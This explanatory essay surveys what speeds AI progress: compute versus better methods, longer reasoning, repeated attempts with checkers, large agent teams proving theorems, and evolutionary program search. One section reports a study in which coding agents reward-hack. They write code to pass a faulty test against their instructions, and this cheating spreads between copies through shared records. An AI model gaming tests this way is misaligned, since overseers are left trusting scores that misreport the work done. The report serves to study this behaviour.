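Evidence from Anthropic suggests more strongly that compute alone doesn't explain faster AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast the company was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found an acceleration there too and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October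 2026* (2026) was published.

Even full data would not cleanly separate the gains from better methods from the gains from more compute, because some methods give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's weights for each token, might be equivalent to 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and four times the compute in a run of 10^25. The developer needs both the method and the larger run to get the fourfold gain, so it can't be attributed entirely to either.

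### Letting the model reason for longer

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. If it has to answer immediately, that is all the computation it can use before it starts its answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, it can build on each result, detect mistakes and try another approach, and may use thousands of times as much computation on the question. Developers train models to do this well with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

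Pretraining loss therefore misses this kind of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, but warned that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. That training can add substantially to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o3, which reasons first, had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

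Ivanov's 19 models allow a rougher estimate for the whole field. Ivanov compared the pretraining loss of these reasoning models, all released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' models.

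It is hard to say how much of that half comes from using more compute per question. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but developers were then simultaneously using more inference compute, relying more on reinforcement learning, and having models write out their reasoning. One of the four measures it examined, from a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions.

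Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. A human engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. AI agents of GPT-5's generation could take on longer tasks as their token budgets grew, but past a certain point more tokens hardly helped.

### Making many attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. It fails every one of k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

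1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99.3 percent after 500. An owner with enough computing power for 500 attempts can therefore be nearly certain of a success, but extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding on any of them.

A low average success rate does not show whether many of the tasks are hopeless. The table compares two sets of tasks on which a model succeeds 1 percent of the time on average.

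| Attempts per task | Solved if p is 1% for every task | Solved if p is 2% for half the tasks and 0 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% |

A single attempt per task can't distinguish the two sets. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so real tasks probably resemble the last column more than the formula's simplest case.

The owner also needs a way to recognize the successful attempt. Suppose that p is 1 percent and that a checker accepts every correct solution but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are correct, and the checker accepts those along with 495 wrong ones. Only one accepted solution in six is right, and more attempts don't change that proportion. A proof checker or a thorough set of software tests makes few such mistakes, but no comparable checker exists for a business plan or a proposed research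 direction.

A model can solve more problems by making more attempts, but it needs a reliable way to identify the correct answers. Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had an open-weight model try to fix real software bugs. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. Software tests identified the successful fixes. On math word problems, 10,000 attempts nearly always included a correct answer. But when the researchers took the most common answer, or used another model to pick one, the results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

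### What a larger budget buys in AI research

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to measure how much an agent gains from a larger budget. An agent's "expenditure horizon" on a problem is the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most productive contributors and estimated that each further 1 percent reduction in time costs about $2,500 in human labor. It then had six models try to beat a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run over five days on tokens and experiments.

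Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster in total, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. At METR's estimated rate of $2,500 per 1 percent, $10,000 of human labor would have made it about 4 percent faster. The horizons depend heavily on that rate. If a 1 percent gain from human labor costs $10,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR also thought its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

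METR found no improvement from the older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when it repeated the measurements, though they had also appeared to make progress at first. Extra attempts can produce false progress when the checker is unreliable. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will often keep one that was fast only by chance.

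Newer models have since done much better in a related contest, in which agents work on the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights during training. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models by how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each closed. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82 percent in 8.7 days. It had closed about 41 percent after 24 hours, so the second half of its progress took nearly eight times as long as the first. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent in 6.1 days, less than Fable 5 had in one, so on this problem a better model made more difference than several extra days of work by a weaker one.

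### Trading training for inference

Training and inference compute can partly replace each other, and Epoch AI lists several ways to do this. A developer can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for each answer, either by training a small model for longer than the scaling laws recommend or by training it on the outputs of a more capable model (distillation). Longer reasoning and repeated attempts with a checker can let a model trained with less compute match one trained with more, but they use more compute per answer.

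Epoch AI uses this exchange to work out how much a developer gains from more compute overall. Let T be the compute for training a model, I the compute for running it, and f(T, I) the output. The argument needs two assumptions:

- For a given model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because it runs twice as many copies.
- A developer can divide the training compute by any factor x and keep the same output by multiplying the inference compute by x^c, where c is a constant.

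Now choose x = T, which reduces the training compute to a single unit. By the trade-off, f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). Since output grows in proportion to inference compute, it follows that

output is proportional to I × T^c

Doubling both training and inference compute therefore multiplies output by 2 × 2^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, output quadruples. In the earlier example, where doubling training compute raised output per unit of inference by 20 percent, c would be about 0.26. Any value of c above zero gives increasing returns, meaning output grows by a larger factor than compute.

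Epoch AI illustrates the consequences with an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the chips go back into AI, half for training and half for inference. With c = 1 and both the stock of chips and the training compute starting at 1, the equations have an exact solution. The number of chips first doubles after 1.05 units of time, the next three doublings take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30 units, and the number becomes infinite at time π, or about 3.14. No real economy could make infinitely many chips, and Epoch AI calls many of the model's assumptions unrealistic, such as that chips never wear out.

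### Whether output really quadruples

For c to equal 1, the better model's tokens must be worth much more than the old model's. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with twice the training compute needs about 1.4 times as much compute to produce each token, so the same chips produce about 30 percent fewer tokens. For output to double, each token has to be worth about 2.8 times as much. That is plausible on a hard task with a reliable checker, where the old model succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts and the new one might succeed in 3 percent. If the old model already succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts, a higher success rate can add very little, and output can double only if the new model does the job with far fewer tokens. The developer can avoid the extra compute per token by keeping the model small and training it on more data, but each token must still be worth twice as much.

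For tasks that the old model can't do at all, the formula underestimates the benefit of training a successor. No amount of inference compute, even if used to run more copies of the old model, would produce the same output, so no value of c describes the exchange.

The trade-off between training and inference also works only within limits, usually a few factors of ten. Epoch AI replies that increasing returns don't require an unlimited trade-off. If a developer increases training and inference together, the ratio between them stays about the same, so the trade-off has to hold only near that ratio. It must still fail eventually, because if output per chip kept growing forever, a model would at some point produce a token with less than one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI concludes that increasing returns end after some number of doublings, which differs from task to task.

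The two gains also arrive at different times. An owner who doubles the number of chips can run twice as many copies the same day, but has to wait for a training run to finish before gaining from a better model. The assumption that twice as many copies produce twice as much fits separate jobs, such as answering different customers, much better than a single research project in which the copies have to divide the work.

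## How much more many copies achieve by working together

Copies working on the same research project have to split the work without repeating each other, and some can't start until others finish. How much they gain from working together depends on the task and on how well they organize themselves.

### How a thousand agents divide one job

In a recent experiment at Anthropic, 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to write theirs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, including the many that human readers take for granted.

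*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the agents worked together. Anthropic's staff gave them 47 smaller results from an earlier run and 60 statements to prove, one of which was the theorem itself. The lead agent had instructions to split the problem into parts and assign them to the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record what they had finished. Each worked on its own virtual machine, checked its proofs there with Lean, and submitted them to a shared version of the code, where a grader checked them again. Other agents could then build on the result.

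A large team of agents can run out of computing resources before its members start to coordinate. When Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that more than half of the runs had to stop or restart.

### Work that has to wait

Suppose a fraction s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, while n copies can share the rest equally. If one copy needs one unit of time for the whole job, n copies need s + (1 − s)/n, so they speed up the job by a factor of

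1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

The part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra copies can speed it up. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with several processors. If 10 percent of the work is sequential, no number of copies can speed up the job more than tenfold, because that tenth takes as long as it did before.

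| Copies | Speedup if 10% of the work is sequential | Speedup if 1% is sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 10 | just under 100 |

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same formula to science. If AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, science as a whole moves only 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic because the bottlenecks may change.

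The formula also assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose 10 percent of a job is sequential, and messages and merging add one ten-thousandth of the job's original length for every copy. The team is then fastest with about 95 copies, which speed up the job 8.4 times. With 1,000 copies, the speedup falls to 5 times.

However, Amdahl's law assumes that the size of the job is fixed, while an owner with more copies can take on a bigger job. A team can test a thousand training methods instead of ten without waiting a hundred times as long for the results. The sequential part then makes up a smaller share of the total work, though the team still can't finish before its longest experiment does.

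### Trammell's parallelization limit

Doubling a factory's workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, but doubling the number of researchers may not double their progress, because a second copy of the same blueprint adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) that extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do, do them at the same time and combine the results.

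Existing tools limit how much research labor a field can use in parallel. Trammell gives the example of trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the limit by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and counts Anthropic's system for coordinating agents as an example.

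The amount of research labor that gets results is then the smaller of the labor available and the limit on how much the field can use. If a field can use 100,000 researchers and a company runs a million copies, 900,000 of them add nothing until the limit rises. Economists' growth models usually leave this limit out. In these models, doubling the workforce may less than double the speed of progress, but every doubling increases it by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is.

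Trammell argues that no company could have enough chips to avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each weight in a ten-trillion-weight model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they often need earlier results to do so, as Shulman and Sandberg suspected.

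Trammell names two limits on AI research in practice. First, much of the computation in a training run has to wait for earlier computation. More chips therefore allow more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, a million AI researchers have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Researchers also have to discover better ways of doing this.

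What happens after AI takes over AI research depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the amount of research labor, it never gets in the way, and progress accelerates just as the usual models predict.
- If it rises more slowly than research labor but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without end, but less steeply.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

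Trammell still considers a technological explosion probable. Copies can start with identical weights and background information, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. The switch from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the limit by a large, one-time amount.

The argument shows that a limit exists, but not that it is low. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's chips could support about ten million workers. If AI research could use that many copies, the limit would hardly matter at first. If it could use only a few thousand, most of the copies would be useless for research. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question. They could do so by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and finding the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

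### Three large efforts in mathematics

Nobody has published such an experiment with thousands of agents, but three mathematics projects from 2026 show what large teams can do. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Anthropic produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its 1,000 agents later reproduced. The company Axiom did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

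| Project | Agents | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion tokens |
| Fermat, first proof | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion tokens, 13 million lines of Lean |
| Fermat, second proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion tokens, nearly 2 million lines |
| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43 million lines of Lean |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a good deal of human management. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations can break down and others to prove that they can't. They also set the agents easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these, about the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents over from the others and gave them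 the Euler solution. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. After the agents found the proof, another model took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 13 million tokens, or 41 per second. They sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens. At 500,000 tokens per day of research, the figure Chan and colleagues used, the total output equals about a thousand years of one person's work. OpenAI's executives told reporters on a call that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

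This is strong evidence that thousands of copies can contribute to a project whose solution nobody knows in advance. It doesn't show how much the number of copies mattered. OpenAI has not published results for 1,000 copies of the same model on the same problem. The model was also considerably more capable than any OpenAI had released.

The two Fermat projects look more like a comparison. The second had between ten and forty times as many agents and took about a ninth of the time. But it also used a newer model and started with a list of milestones and 47 finished results, so the additional agents may account for only part of the speedup. People also did less in the second project. In the first, the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng gave occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon, while in the second the lead agent received only 19 automatic reminders of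 the remaining time.

Axiom's agents had more help. Its engineers and mathematicians directed the work, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The agents began with a blueprint from Axiom's staff that covered 139 papers and books. They still had problems to solve, because the published proof contained errors. Most were minor, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy, and one part needed a different approach.

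### Why machine-checked proofs are easy to divide

A theorem in Lean has an exact statement, and anyone who uses it in another proof needs only that statement. One agent can therefore prove a theorem from five smaller results while five others are still proving them. Until they finish, a placeholder stands in for each missing proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the finished proof contains no placeholders.

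Lean also checks each piece separately, so an agent can build on the work of a thousand others without trusting any of them. Human mathematicians can't usually do that. When Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

Even with these advantages, Anthropic's first teams of agents failed. They made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, describes the platform's central idea as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents can see which statements still need a proof and which are ready to work on. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files so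 that many agents can write at once, and gives each theorem a plain-language description so that others can find and reuse it. In Trammell's terms, this is parallelization technology, and with it dozens of agents finished the project in 11 days.

A Lean check guarantees that a proof follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about using Lean, recommends additional tests whenever AI has written the code. For Fermat, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its statement of the theorem matched the one in Lean's standard mathematics library. Papers without Lean code lack even the Lean check. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, and has since retracted three of those without it because of a sign error.

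Formalizing a known proof is also easier to plan than finding a new one, because the published proof already breaks the problem into steps. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. The Navier–Stokes work is better evidence about research because the agents had to find the steps themselves.

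Most work can't be checked as well as a proof in Lean. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the coding company Cursor had let a swarm of agents spend a week building a web browser without human intervention. Cursor's chief executive said the browser "kind of works". A browser component can pass its own tests and still fail when combined with the others.

AI research has tests too, but someone must decide what to test and whether the result means anything. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had eight agents, each on its own chip, run experiments on one problem in training a small language model. Rhodes reports in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* that running the agents in parallel worked, but their scientific judgment was poor. The test was small, and the models have since improved.

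### One agent compared with a team

None of these projects shows what a single agent could have done with the same computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google researchers, compared single agents with teams of up to four that had the same total budget. It tested nine models both ways on six kinds of tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately and merged their answers at the end. In others they discussed the problem with each other, followed a coordinator, or did both.

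| Task | Success rate of teams compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | from 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | from 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Command-line tasks | from 19% lower to 2% higher |
| Fixing software bugs | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

The average difference across all tasks and types of team was −0.3 percent. Teams did better at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. The coordinator then had more material than a single agent would have gathered by working through the same sources one at a time.

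Teams of agents did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft because each step depended on the previous one. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and finished in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third did necessary work, and the messages between agents left fewer tokens for the task.

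Teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. They helped least where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, since there was less room for improvement. Kim and colleagues calculated that teams without any cross-checking amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. That measure counts the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by 10 to 30 percent.

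These results don't directly contradict the argument for copying, because an owner with spare chips can give every new copy its own computing budget, whereas Kim and colleagues made the teams divide one. The results matter more when chips are scarce and the owner has to choose between running a second copy and letting the first one think for longer. The study also used models from 2025, and nobody can infer from teams of four how ten thousand agents will perform. Its formula for predicting performance accounts for only 37 percent of the variation on new cases, although it picked the best type of team in 87 percent of them.

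A follow-up paper, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), tests these principles on agents that deal with users, which the earlier work had left out. It concludes that developers of such agents should have to show that a team is worth using before they choose it over a single agent.

In August 2026, Anthropic compared larger teams by having agents look for bugs in 15 open-source programs. According to a Chinese-language summary, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a group of 45 agents using Anthropic's model Mythos Preview shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. The group found 266 bugs using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. The group therefore found three times as many bugs per token, but about half of its bugs were in parts of the code that the independent agents hadn't been asked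 to search. In the parts that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per bug.

The two methods found mostly different bugs, with only 12 in common. The group chose where to look and gradually developed its own tools and specialties, which Anthropic expects to become a bigger advantage as models improve. Groups did less well on tasks whose parts depended on each other. Adding agents didn't reliably speed up these tasks, and some groups avoided conflicts by dividing the work so completely that their members hardly cooperated.

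Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests this is because agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble working as long-term colleagues with their own goals and nobody in charge. This fits the mathematical projects, where a Lean statement is about as clear a request as one agent can give another.

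### What identical copies share

Every copy of a model has the same skills, so a lead agent can give any task to any helper. Copies also have little trouble understanding one another's notes. A new copy can start with everything an experienced one has written down, while human teams take years to build that much shared understanding.

But copies share blind spots, so a copy reviewing another's work may well miss the same errors. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

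A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose n copies each estimate how promising a research idea is, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of all the estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula with correlation in place of sequential work. If the correlation is 0.1, a million copies judge the idea no better than ten independent experts of the same ability would. The formula applies to shared judgments, such as which research direction to pursue. It doesn't limit copies that are working on different lemmas.

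Anthropic's experiments found related problems. Agents built on the same model tended to make the same important decisions, and could crowd one another out by all choosing the same option. When each member of a group held only part of the relevant information, most groups failed to combine it. Even the best groups chose the right answer only about 85 percent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information. Making the agents more skeptical led them to dismiss correct objections, while making them more open made them easier to manipulate.

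Developers can make copies less alike. OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches to Navier–Stokes, and Karpathy used four agents from each of two companies. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make a team of AI systems more diverse than a human team of the same size, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

### How cheating spreads between copies

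Copies that learn from each other's work can also learn bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it.

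When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work.

In some teams, agents began cheating without a planted example. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

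Catching cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission, which fits the higher rates of cheating when it appears. The record also shows them a method that works, which would explain why they copy even rejected cheats.

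The cheating partly carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70 percent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. The agents' weights never changed, so most of the effect came from what they had read in the same conversation.

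Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent of agents over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, cheating didn't spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

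How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all of Anthropic's models. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments made cheating unusually tempting, because every problem had a test that honest code couldn't pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

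Teams of AI researchers could easily face a similar temptation. They would often try to improve an automatic score, such as the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun, and share whatever improved it. If one agent found a flaw in the scoring, the others would learn how to exploit it from the same shared record they use to avoid repeating work. Marking the cheat as rejected would probably not be enough, so the owner would have to remove it from the record and fix the score.

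## Selecting and copying the programs that score best

The agents in these teams started out as identical copies. An owner can also make copies that differ slightly, test them all and copy only the best, much as a breeder would. The procedure has six steps:

1. Start with a working program and a scorer, an automatic test that gives any version of the program a number.
2. Pick one or more parents from the versions kept so far, usually favoring high scores.
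3. Copy each parent and change the copy.
4. Run the scorer on these changed copies, or variants.
5. Keep the variants that do well enough and discard the rest.
6. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out, then use the best version.

Some systems copy a model's weights, while others copy ordinary code or an agent's design, meaning the instructions, tools and procedures around a model whose weights never change.

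### What more variants buy

Most changes to a good program make it worse, so the owner depends on the few that help. Suppose the effects of changes on training speed follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of −1 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percent. The best variant then gains, on average:

| Variants tested | Standard deviations above the average | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
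| 1 | 0 | −1.0% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of variants tested adds less than the one before. An owner who can run 1,000 tests does better to run ten rounds of 100, starting each round from the last winner. Ten gains of 1.5 percent compound to about 16 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for one large round. But the ten rounds have to run one after another, and the calculation assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. The bell curve may also underestimate the gains from large searches. If a rare change helps far more than all the others, a search of a million variants is much more likely to include it than a small search is.

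Luck affects the scores too, and selection favors lucky variants. Let μ be the average gain, σ the standard deviation of the real gains, e the standard deviation of the scoring error, and m the number in the middle column of the table. The winner's real gain is then, on average,

μ + m × σ² / √(σ² + e²)

If the scoring error in the example is as large as the real differences (1 percent), the best of 100 variants appears to gain about 2.5 percent but really gains about 0.8 percent. Testing that variant again on fresh data reveals the difference.

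### Population-based training

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) applied the loop to models still in training. Training results depend on settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Researchers at the time often trained many models to the end with random settings and kept the best, which wasted most of the computation on poor models.

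Population-based training runs 10 to 80 models in parallel and compares them at intervals. In one version, the algorithm replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a model in the bottom fifth of the ranking with those of a random model in the top fifth. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

Copying raised the average score of 40 models learning to play 15 levels of a 3D game from 93 to 106 percent of human performance. It raised the average from 147 to 181 percent with 80 models on each of four Atari games, but only from 36 to 39 percent with 30 models on tasks from the game StarCraft II. The comparison groups had just as many models, with random settings, so these gains took no extra compute.

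In a translation test, most of the gain carried over to new data. A group of 32 models, each on its own chip, produced one that beat a carefully hand-tuned model by 0.52 BLEU points on the sentences used for selection and by 0.35 on separate test sentences. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and both models scored between 22 and 25.

Population based training gave unreliable results with populations of 10 or fewer. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, and larger ones added progressively less. Li, Dalibard and colleagues later used the method for a model that generates speech, in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019). The method takes no longer than a single training run, but a population of 40 needs 40 times the compute. A company whose whole cluster trains one model doesn't have enough compute to do that at full size. It has to run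 the selection on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones if they involve the scale-dependent methods that Davidson describes.

### AlphaEvolve

Random changes work for a number such as the learning rate, but a random edit to a program usually breaks it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models for step 3 because they can make sensible edits. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple first program and a scorer. According to the paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model then proposes many changes, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better ones. A database stores the programs with their scores, and a search algorithm picks which ones the models edit next.

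One resulting program schedules jobs in Google's data centers and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. Another speeds up an important matrix multiplication in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which shortened the whole training by 1 percent. The overall gain was smaller because, judging by these figures, the multiplication took up only about a twentieth of the training time, an example of Amdahl's law.

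AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in 20 percent. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 algorithm needs. The search for matrix methods took 15 successive changes to the starting code.

Google DeepMind's announcement says that optimizing such operations takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, but doesn't give the number of variants or the compute used. The gains are easier to judge, because the scheduling program had run in Google's data centers for over a year. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips and reported that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed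 of one of its largest models. Each of these programs solves only the problem its scorer measured, so a good schedule for Google's data centers doesn't help with matrix multiplication.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that modifies its own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

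The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, another model read the logs of a parent agent's failed tasks and suggested an improvement. The parent added the improvement to a copy of its own code, and the copy was then tested on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. To save money, every variant first tried 10 tasks, and only promising ones went on to 60 and then 200.

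The search keeps every variant that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The chance of choosing a variant as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks a variant solves and n is the number of working children it already has. A variant that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27. The rule therefore often selects a weaker variant that has no working children yet.

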